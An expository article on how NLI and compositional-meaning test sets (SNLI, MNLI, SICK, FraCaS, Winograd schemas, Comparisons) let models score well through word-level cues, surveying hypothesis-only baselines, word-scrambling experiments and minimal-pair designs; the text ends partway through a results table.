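# Test sets for compositional meaning in language models, and how they make word-level information insufficient

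## Compositional meaning and the limits of knowing the words

Diagnostic challenge datasets for compositional meaning test language models on items whose right answers depend on how words combine, so word meanings alone are not enough. For example, "the dog chased the girl" and "the girl chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A system that used only the meanings of the words, and not their order, could not distinguish the two sentences.

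Composition means deriving the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. It lets people understand sentences they have never seen before. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a turquoise giraffe that recites a sonnet but does not forgive the flight attendant. Any English speaker understands this at once, even though the scenario is new to them. A system without composition would need to have memorized every possible sentence.

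Much of the work on composition concerns two components of meaning, semantic role and the scope of negation. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. In "the dog chased the girl", the dog is the agent (it does the chasing) and the girl is the patient (she is chased). The dog is still the agent in "the girl was chased by the dog", so position alone doesn't determine role. The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, compare "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher" with "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher". The two sentences use nearly the same words, but the professor recommended someone only in the first.

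### Natural language inference

A test of meaning needs a question with an answer that somebody can check. In natural language inference (NLI) the question is whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, or contradicts it, or leaves it open. The usual name for the last label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example of each for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

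| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The premise mentions neither the dogs' age nor a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking but are compatible if they describe different ones. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting sentences about photographs.

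The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote one new sentence per label for each caption. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the label picked by at least three of the five people became the official one. At least three people agreed on 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Individual annotators matched the official label 89% of the time, so a model that scores in the high eighties matches the official labels about as often as a typical annotator.

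Photo captions describe concrete, visible scenes and rarely mention beliefs, obligations or the order of events. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore used much the same method on ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel guides and government documents. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can test how well a model handles styles it was not trained on.

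Williams and colleagues chose NLI because they thought it required little besides a good grasp of sentence meaning, which includes both word meanings and how they combine. But an individual item may not require both. Knowing that dogs are animals and fields are outdoors is almost enough to infer "there are animals outdoors" from "two dogs are running through a field". The instructions to the crowdworkers did not ensure that the inference in each pair would depend on how its words combine.

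### What averaging throws away

A bag-of-words model sees which words occur in a text but not their order or structure. The common recipe starts from word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text such that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The model then represents a sentence of *n* words by the average of their vectors:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}_i$$

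Suppose, with made-up vectors of two numbers each, that *dog* is (2, 0), *chased* is (1, 3) and *girl* is (0, 3). The vector for "dog chased girl" is then

$$\left(\frac{2+1+0}{3},\ \frac{0+3+3}{3}\right) = (1, 2)$$

and the vector for "girl chased dog" is

$$\left(\frac{0+1+2}{3},\ \frac{3+3+0}{3}\right) = (1, 2).$$

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but their sum is still the same in any order. Any classifier that uses only this sum receives identical input for the two sentences and must give both the same answer. If a test contains both sentences with opposite labels, the classifier gets exactly one right.

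Ettinger and colleagues checked this in a small experiment in 2016. They turned sentences into vectors by three methods, two of which average word vectors, and trained a simple classifier on 1,000 sentences for each task. With all three kinds of vector, the classifier could tell with 100% accuracy whether a sentence contained the word "school". The second task used only sentences that contained "school", and the classifier had to decide whether the school was the agent or the patient. The averaging methods scored 48.0% and 48.6%, no better than chance, while Skip-Thought, a network that reads words in sequence, scored 91.2%. The higher score is not yet evidence of composition, because the sentences were plain actives and passives, and Ettinger and colleagues note that a fairly simple rule about word order would have been enough.

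Using a bag-of-words model as a baseline has two complications. First, such a model can beat chance on a question about word order. Ettinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Adi and colleagues (2016) in which averaged word vectors reached 70% on a two-way question about order. Averaging discards the order of the words in a sentence, so the classifier must have relied on which orders are common in general, such as cats chasing mice more often than the reverse. Second, averaging also blurs the words themselves, so a model that outscores a bag of words may only have preserved more information about which words are present. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, and their Comparisons dataset instead checks whether a model responds differently when the same words change places.

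Current language models receive each word's position along with the word, so they can use word order. They could still behave like bag-of-words models, which ignore order, when the words alone are enough to determine the right answer.

### Chance, surface cues and shortcuts

A score is meaningful only when compared with what a system could get without reading the text. With *k* equally frequent labels, random guessing scores 1/*k* on average, which is a third on a three-label task and a half on a yes-or-no question. If the labels are uneven, the baseline is the share of the most frequent label. This baseline is 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on the MNLI genres that also occur in training.

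Williams and colleagues ran a bag-of-words model on both, representing each sentence as the sum of its word vectors. It scored 80.6% on SNLI and 64.8% on MNLI. ESIM, a network that ranked with the best on SNLI in 2017, scored 86.7% and 72.3%. Most of the distance from the floor to the strongest system of the day was therefore open to a model with no access to word order. (It did know which words came from the premise and which from the hypothesis.)

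These results come from ordinary test sets, which are drawn at random from the same collection as the training data. Statisticians call the two samples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Such a test set gives a fair estimate of how a model will do on more material of the same kind, but it shows much less about how the model gets its answers, because any habit of the people who wrote the training items shows up in the test items too. The extra genres in MNLI reduce this similarity only a little. Their premises come from unfamiliar sources, but workers from the same pool wrote the hypotheses to similar instructions, and ESIM did almost as well on the unfamiliar genres (72.1%) as on the familiar ones.

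A surface cue is a feature, such as a single word or the amount of word overlap, that predicts the label in a dataset without determining it in the language. A shortcut is a rule that relies on surface cues and fails where they mislead. Bowman and colleagues described a likely case when they released SNLI. Their workers tended to write hypotheses that kept the premise's topic in the same position, so a model could usually assume that the two sentences had parallel structures. All the models they compared wrongly labelled the premise "A man wearing padded arm protection is being bitten by a German shepherd dog" as entailing the hypothesis "A man bit a dog". They also mislabelled a pair in which a woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup in one sentence and a soup bowl prepares a woman in the other. The best of these models, which was small by later standards, got about 78% of the SNLI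 test set right. Errors like these barely lowered that figure because such pairs are rare.

A challenge dataset tests one specified ability instead of sampling typical inputs. It uses items in which the surface cue does not lead to the correct answer, making such cases more common than in a typical sample. Often the items form minimal pairs, in which two items differ in one small respect that changes the correct answer.

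### From systematicity to SICK

These datasets address a worry that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks. They started from the observation, which they called systematicity, that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of these, since it is possible to learn one entry without the next, but ordinary speakers always understand both. The only explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn could see was that the two sentences, and the two thoughts, consist of the same parts in different arrangements, with each word adding roughly the same meaning to both. They treated idioms such as "kicked the bucket" as exceptions. Connectionist networks, on their reading,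 had associations between nodes but no parts and wholes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered an obvious repair, tagging each word with its role. But the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} fits both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because the tags don't record which words belong to the same clause. They granted that a network could implement a machine that manipulates structured symbols, but argued that the explanation would then lie in the symbols. Connectionists replied with working models, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether those models met the challenge. The two sides had sentence pairs as a criterion but no agreed way to measure success on it.

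In 1996 the FraCaS project, a collaboration on computational semantics, tried to measure compositional understanding with handwritten inference problems, each with one or more premises, a question and an answer. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later put them into machine-readable form and counted 346, under nine topics such as quantifiers, ellipsis and comparatives. In one problem, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" supports the conclusion that some delegates finished the survey. In another, "No delegate finished the report on time" does not support the conclusion that no delegate finished the report, since somebody may have finished it late. Apart from the change from survey to report, the two problems are nearly a minimal pair, and they isolate one difference in how "some" and "no" combine with the rest of a sentence.

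FraCaS controlled the phenomenon under test and, by making the premises the only source of information, most outside knowledge. It did not balance the answers, of which about 52% are "yes" and 9% are "no", so a system that always said "yes" would be right more than half the time. Some topics also have very few problems, and verbs have only eight.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, designed so that surface cues would not give the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The test picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun", gives the same answer for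 both sentences, so it has a 50% chance of being right.

The pairing does not remove cues that involve the changed word itself, so the writers had to rely on their own judgement to avoid them. Levesque and colleagues warn against "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. They also replaced a racecar with a delivery truck in a sentence about speed, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in any large body of text. When a word is swapped, the two sentences no longer contain the same words, so a system could in principle answer by association, which it could not do for the sentences about the dog and the girl.

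The Winograd Schema Challenge went unsolved for most of a decade, and then language models solved it within a year. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. In May 2019 a pretrained language model reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Kocijan and his colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's original proposers, conclude that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. They also concede that nobody could properly check whether a schema met the conditions, because ruling out answers by word co-occurrence requires deciding which body of text to count in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks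 for this narrow problem without making progress on understanding.

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* to test models that build sentence meanings out of word vectors. The dataset has about 10,000 sentence pairs rich in the lexical, syntactic and semantic phenomena such models should handle. It leaves out idioms, named entities and telegraphic language, which the models were not meant to cover. Crowdworkers rated the relatedness of each pair on a five-point scale and gave it one of the three NLI labels.

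This kept out irrelevant difficulties but not surface cues. Bowman and colleagues merged SICK's neutral and contradiction labels into one. A system that always chose the merged label would have scored 71%, and a standard classifier they trained on SICK scored 71.4%. Ettinger and colleagues observed in 2016 that 98.9% of the pairs SICK's builders made by adding a modifier to a sentence are entailments. They also cite a finding by Bentivogli and colleagues, several of whom had built the dataset, that a system could identify 86.4% of the contradictions just by detecting a negation.

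## What ordinary test sets reward

A model trained on SICK could learn to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences differ only by an added modifier. This rule is wrong in English, because "some dogs are running" does not entail "some brown dogs are running". But the rule would rarely give a wrong answer on SICK's own test items, so it would barely lower the model's score.

The same goes for any mistake that the items in a collection rarely bring out. Suppose that model A works out who did what to whom. Model B answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and otherwise answers as A does. Two pairs from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, show where the models differ:

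| Premise | Hypothesis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

If a test set has *n* items and the models disagree on *k* of them, their accuracies can differ by at most *k*/*n*:

$$|\text{acc}(A) - \text{acc}(B)| \le \frac{k}{n}$$

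If the test set contains no pairs like the one in the second row, *k* is zero and the two models get the same score, however differently they treat other sentences. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because *k* grows only in proportion to *n*. If the data is split randomly, the training set has the same gap, so training does little to favor A's rule over B's, and researchers are unlikely to notice from the test results which rule a model learned.

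McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label supports the overlap rule in 2,158 of them and contradicts it in 261, so the rule is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second surface rule about negation, without giving up the overlap rule. The training set has about 393,000 pairs, so a test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain six or seven of the exceptions. A model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

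These counts show that a model could rely on the shortcut and make few errors, but they don't show whether models do rely on it. McCoy and colleagues tested that separately with HANS, a set of generated sentences on which models that did well on MNLI mostly failed.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

The overlap rule compares the two sentences, but in 2018 two groups found that a classifier could do well on NLI without seeing the premise. This should be impossible if the task works as intended, since a hypothesis like "a woman is sleeping" can only be an entailment or a contradiction relative to a premise.

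Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels. Using just single words and pairs of neighbouring words, the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. It scored 53.9% on the MNLI test set with familiar genres and 52.3% on the one with unfamiliar genres, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

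*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports slightly better results with a neural network, 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. The network did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten datasets. One of the six tests properties of semantic roles, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The network scored 86.6% on it from the hypothesis alone, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%. A reader could probably guess many of these answers without the premise too, since judges are usually aware of what happens around them.

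On SICK, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most frequent label, even though negation marks most of the dataset's contradictions. Like other partial-input baselines, a hypothesis-only model can miss cues that are present in the data.

Gururangan and colleagues traced the SNLI cues to the way crowdworkers wrote their sentences. To find the words most typical of each label, they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

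$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero when the two are independent, and high when the word appears unusually often with that label. By this measure, "outdoors" and "animal" were among the top five words for entailment in the SNLI dataset. Both echo the entailment example, about animals outdoors, in the instructions for the workers who wrote the hypotheses. The neutral example contained the phrase "to catch a stick", and phrases of purpose were typical of neutral hypotheses. For contradictions, many workers wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. Others wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

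No single word accounts for much of the 67%. "Sleeping" occurs in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Hypothesis length is also a cue. Half of the neutral hypotheses have nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. A classifier combines many weak cues like these, so deleting a few telltale words from the dataset would not fix the problem.

A model that sees both sentences may not rely on the cues in a dataset. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The ESIM network scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second. It must have used the premise to some extent, since 71.3% is far above chance. The gap suggests that it also used the cues, although items with misleading cues may also be harder for other reasons.

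*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites similar findings for tasks other than NLI. Fact-verification systems that see only the claim can compete with systems that also see the evidence. Many questions written to require facts from two passages can be answered from just one.

### Overlap, antonyms and negation

Other cues in SNLI depend on how the words of the two sentences relate. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked SNLI's pairs by the share of words the two sentences have in common. They also looked for pairs in which one sentence contains the opposite of a word in the other, and for pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't".

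| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The 1,000 pairs with most overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |
| Pairs with antonyms | 18.0% | 20.8% | 61.2% |
| Pairs with a negation | 20.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% |

Among the 1,000 pairs with the most overlap, 91.5% are entailment or neutral, so by this measure overlap mainly indicates that a pair is not a contradiction. A model that always answered "entailment" for these pairs would be right only half the time. Overlap is a much stronger cue for entailment when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. According to Gururangan and colleagues, this is true of 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI but only 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of such pairs are entailments. Workers could write these hypotheses quickly by deleting words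 from the caption.

Antonyms and negations point towards contradiction, but only 12.2% of the contradictions contain antonyms and only 3.3% contain a negation. The antonym cue also fails in the high-overlap part of SNLI, where pairs with antonyms are slightly more often entailments (34.3%) than contradictions (28.9%). A model that always took antonyms as a sign of contradiction would do well on SNLI as a whole and badly on this part, but high-overlap pairs with antonyms are too rare to affect its overall score much.

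### Taking word order away

Counting cues shows how well a model could score by relying on them. To measure how much a model's score depends on word order, researchers can remove that order. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) did this in two ways with networks that were among the best on SNLI.

Their networks had recurrent layers, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward from each word to the next. The later stages matched words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and pooled the results, and these operations ignore order. In the first experiment Nie and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers with ordinary ones that process each word separately. In the second they kept the recurrent layers but shuffled the words of every training sentence, and then tested the networks on normal sentences. All the results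 are accuracies on development data, with the familiar genres of MNLI:

| Network and dataset | Original | Recurrent layers replaced | Trained on shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, SNLI | 88.17% | 82.37% | 86.79% |
| DR-BiLSTM, SNLI | 88.28% | 82.81% | 86.90% |
| ESIM, MNLI | 76.16% | 68.98% | 73.70% |
| DR-BiLSTM, MNLI | 76.90% | 70.11% | 73.27% |

ESIM still scored 82.37% on SNLI without access to word order. Another network, which turns each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, lost less, falling from 86.47% to 85.02%. Training on shuffled words lowered ESIM's score by only 1.38 points on SNLI and 2.46 on MNLI.

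Shuffling did less damage than replacing the recurrent layers, although neither version could learn much about English word order. This is probably because recurrent layers, besides tracking order, let the representation of each word depend on the other words in its sentence, which may help even when the order is random. If so, part of the 5.8 points that ESIM lost when its layers were replaced was unrelated to order, and the shuffling experiment gives the better estimate of how much order contributed. Either way, a model with no information about structure would have scored only slightly below the best systems of 2018.

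Pretrained models soon overtook these networks. They learn from large amounts of general text before seeing any NLI pairs, and researchers had found signs of syntactic knowledge in them. The main example in *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) is RoBERTa, a pretrained model that scored 90.6% on MNLI after training on it. Sinha and colleagues made 100 scrambled versions of each test item, moving every word in both sentences from its original position, and checked how often RoBERTa still gave the official label.

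For 98.7% of the items, at least one of the 100 scrambled versions got the official label. This is the study's best-known figure, but a system guessing at random among three labels would match it for practically every item. The averages are more informative. When RoBERTa had labeled the original sentences correctly, it also labeled 70.7% of their scrambled versions correctly. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100% on this measure, because scrambling doesn't change its input, while random guessing would score about 33%. RoBERTa was also usually confident in its answers on scrambled text, so it wasn't guessing. It depended on word order for some items, but for most scrambled versions the words alone were enough for it to choose the official label.

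Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts on NLI, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly. The researchers had picked only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between RoBERTa and people, but it does show that people find the task hard.

A model that can label scrambled sentences may still use word order in normal ones. It might, for instance, label the scrambled ones by reconstructing their original order from the words. Sinha and colleagues found some support for this, since RoBERTa was more likely to accept scrambled versions in which words had neighbours of the usual grammatical kind.

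Their last experiment directly demonstrates that different rules can agree on the test data. They trained RoBERTa again, this time adding scrambled pairs and rewarding the model for being undecided about them. The share of items with at least one scrambled version that the model labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Accuracy on normal MNLI items hardly moved, from 90.5% to 90.8%, so it could not show which version of RoBERTa confidently labelled scrambled text.

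### When language models write the data

If the cues come from hurried crowdworkers, having a language model write the hypotheses might avoid them. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, premises from SNLI and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received.

They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI's human-written sentences. One was a simple word-counting method, and the other was BERT, a pretrained model from 2018. Their accuracies were 64% and 72% on SNLI's own evaluation items, and 82% and 88% on GPT-4's items, although their training data contained no sentences by GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same cues as the crowdworkers, and used them more consistently. Copying does not explain the higher accuracies, because GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words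 with the human ones for the same premises. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on model-written hypotheses, its accuracy was between 86% and 96% on items by the same model.

The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs, 92% of the time in a contradiction, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak still agreed with 94.3% of the labels for GPT-4's items and 92.7% of those for SNLI. The problem is how the items are distributed, so checking them one by one would not have revealed it.

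Multiple-choice tests with model-written options have a similar weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a test built largely from human exam questions, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers. The trained model scored 41% on it, compared with 10% for guessing. Although the extra options made guessing less effective, they made the test slightly easier for a model that had learned to recognise machine-written wrong answers.

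### Whether current models use the cues

The networks of 2018 learned NLI from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs in SNLI or MNLI, so they could easily learn the habits of the datasets' writers too. Current language models usually get an instruction and perhaps a few examples, so they should have less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset, though their pretraining data may have included it.

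In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on several NLI datasets. The best models scored 80 to 90% when given a few examples, and the researchers found no sign that leaked test items had raised the scores. They also read 40 of the MNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong, and in every one, people could reasonably disagree about the label. At that level, a higher MNLI score may only mean closer agreement with debatable labels, and it is very little evidence of how well a model handles sentence structure. By 2024, NLI scores had nearly disappeared from reports on new models.

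Asking a current model to answer without the premise is a weak test for cues if the model hasn't been trained on the dataset. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, the open model Gemma 3 scored about 87 on the normal items and about 77 on the hard ones when it saw both sentences. With the hypothesis alone, it scored between 21 and 28 across the two sets. The dataset's builders put chance at 33.3 on this measure and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But nobody had trained Gemma on the dataset's hypotheses, so it had no way to learn which words go with which label. Training made a large difference in experiments by Chandak and colleagues, where Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training on such items, but only 23% when they simply asked it to choose.

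In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), all twelve language models tested, including GPT-5, beat chance from the answer options alone. GPT-5 scored 55.7% this way on a set of school science questions. Balepur and colleagues read 180 written explanations by three of the models. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed at the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. The explanations may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers. Still, a strong model's success without the question is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than the 67% that a word-counting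 classifier scored on SNLI.

The evidence on word order is also mixed. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could find the answer to a competition mathematics problem in a worked solution with all its words shuffled. They succeeded 62 to 90% of the time, but almost never when random words replaced the originals. The words alone are nearly sufficient for this task, so the result shows only that models can sometimes do without word order.

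Measurements of the models' internal vectors suggest that the models do represent structure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how similarly two models' vectors arrange the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 for normal sentences and 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but only 0.22 when one model received the same words in scrambled order. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but its effect grew in deeper layers.

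But shared words still strongly affect these vectors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence, a paraphrase and a third sentence that used many of the same words but meant something else. A model succeeded when it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the third sentence. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed, though less often in their later layers. Models trained to place similar meanings close together did almost perfectly when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as which participant was the subject and which the object.

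## Pairs with the same words and different meanings

On SNLI and MNLI, a model can score well without using word order because the words alone usually indicate the right label. The strictest way to prevent this is to pair every test item with one that has exactly the same words but a different correct answer. For example, two items could share the premise "the woman is more cheerful than the man", which entails the hypothesis "the man is less cheerful than the woman" and contradicts the hypothesis "the woman is less cheerful than the man".

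### Why the words alone give at most 50%

For an NLI item $x$, let $b(x)$ record which words occur in the premise and which in the hypothesis, and how often, but not their order. If a classifier $f$ sees only the words, its answer depends only on $b(x)$. Now take an item $x$ with label $y$ and its partner $x'$ with a different label $y'$. The words are the same, so $b(x) = b(x')$ and therefore $f(x) = f(x')$. One answer cannot match two different labels, so the classifier gets at most one of the two items right. A test set of $n$ such pairs has $2n$ items, which gives

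$$\text{acc}(f) \le \frac{n}{2n} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A larger classifier or better word vectors can't raise the average score above 50%. Guessing can't either, because the probabilities of answering $y$ and $y'$ add up to at most 1.

The 50% limit holds only if the test set contains both members of each pair. If a set contains only swapped sentences that are contradictions, a classifier that ignores word order can get every item right by always answering "contradiction". The limit also applies only to models that ignore order completely, so a score reliably above 50% shows that a model uses order in some way, but not that it works out what the sentences mean.

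### The Comparisons dataset

Dasgupta and colleagues built their Comparisons dataset on this principle. They chose comparisons because a program can easily generate many of them, and because exchanging the two people in a comparison changes its meaning. The dataset has three types of item, with 14,670 sentence pairs of each. For the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the hypotheses are:

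| Type | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. |
| More-less | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. |

The two hypotheses in each row have the same words. Half of the items of each type are entailments and half are contradictions. All the words occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure by a model trained on SNLI.

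Dasgupta and colleagues tested two such models. InferSent, a leading network at the time, processes the words of each sentence in order and turns the sentence into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A classifier then compares the vectors of the premise and the hypothesis. The other model averages the vectors of the words in each sentence.

| Test | Bag of words | InferSent |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 53.99% | 84.84% |
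| Comparisons, same | 50.0% | 50.37% |
| Comparisons, more-less | 30.24% | 50.35% |
| Comparisons, not | 48.98% | 45.24% |

The bag-of-words model could score below 50% because it had a third label, "neutral". If it labels both partners in a pair "entailment" or both "contradiction", it gets exactly one right, but if it labels both "neutral", it gets both wrong. Its accuracy is therefore $(1-u)/2$, where $u$ is the share of pairs it labels neutral. A score of 30.24% means it labelled about 40% of the more-less pairs neutral.

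This makes the bag-of-words model's score a poor baseline. InferSent beat it by 20 points on the more-less items, but InferSent labelled nearly all of them contradictions, and a model that gave every item that label would have scored 50%. It also labelled nearly all the "same" items entailments and favoured "contradiction" for the "not" items. These answers fit the overlap, antonym and negation cues in SNLI. The bag-of-words score on SNLI is misleading too. The order-blind model that Williams and colleagues tested did far better there, so most of InferSent's 31-point lead on SNLI need not come from sentence structure.

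Even so, word order did affect InferSent's answers. On the "not" items, it answered "entailment" more often for the true contradictions than for the true entailments, and the difference was far too large to be chance. In these items, the contradictory hypotheses keep the premise's word order, while the entailed ones reverse it. Dasgupta and colleagues tentatively suggest that InferSent had learned to treat a changed order as a sign against entailment. That rule would give wrong answers on these items, so using word order may have lowered InferSent's score.

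### What training on comparisons teaches

InferSent could have failed because of its design or because of its training data. To find out which, Dasgupta and colleagues set aside about 40,000 of the comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sentence pair in both sets.

They first trained the SNLI-trained model further on the comparisons alone. Its accuracy on the test comparisons rose from 45.36% to 99.8%, but its accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.84% to 56.37%. They then trained InferSent from scratch on both datasets combined, and it scored over 99% on the comparisons and 84.96% on SNLI. The network could therefore learn the comparisons without losing accuracy on SNLI, even though the comparison set was only about 7% the size of SNLI. It had originally failed because its training data did not require it to learn more than the cues.

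It is less clear what the new model had learned. For a premise of the form "X is more Y than Z", two surface facts about the hypothesis determine the label:

| Order of X and Z | "Less" or "not" added | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Same | No | Entailment |
| Reversed | No | Contradiction |
| Same | Yes | Contradiction |
| Reversed | Yes | Entailment |

The label is "contradiction" when exactly one of the two changes has occurred. A model can apply this rule without representing what a comparison means. It can also score two thirds overall using order alone, by answering "contradiction" when the order is the same and "entailment" when it is reversed. This gets all the more-less and "not" items right and all the "same" items wrong.

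The two-fact rule fails on some sentences that Comparisons doesn't contain. "The man is as cheerful as the woman" follows from "the woman is as cheerful as the man", but the rule gives "contradiction" because the order has changed and nothing has been added. It also gives "contradiction" for "the woman is not less cheerful than the man", which follows from "the woman is more cheerful than the man". A model that interpreted comparisons correctly would get both right, but it would get the same score on Comparisons as a model that used the rule.

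In a follow-up, *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) tested whether the model trained on both datasets could handle comparisons between things that were not in its training data. It scored 82.0% with new nouns, 83.2% with random vectors in place of real words, and 84.9% with long phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us". The original InferSent scored about 48% with the new nouns and the random vectors. The new model had therefore learned something general about the form of a comparison, although the two-fact rule would work on new nouns just as well as understanding would.

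Other results fit neither explanation. When adjectives replaced the nouns, as in "the punctual is more cheerful than the man", the model scored 49.3%. Such sentences have no clear meaning, so the low score is hardly a mistake, but a rule about word order and added words would still have worked on them.

The most informative experiment used 920 noun phrases, which the researchers divided at random into two groups. They trained three versions of InferSent. All three saw the first group in both "same" and more-less comparisons, but they differed in how they saw the second group. These are the scores on test items with phrases from the second group:

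| Second group in training | "Same" items | More-less items |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 95.78% | 95.72% |
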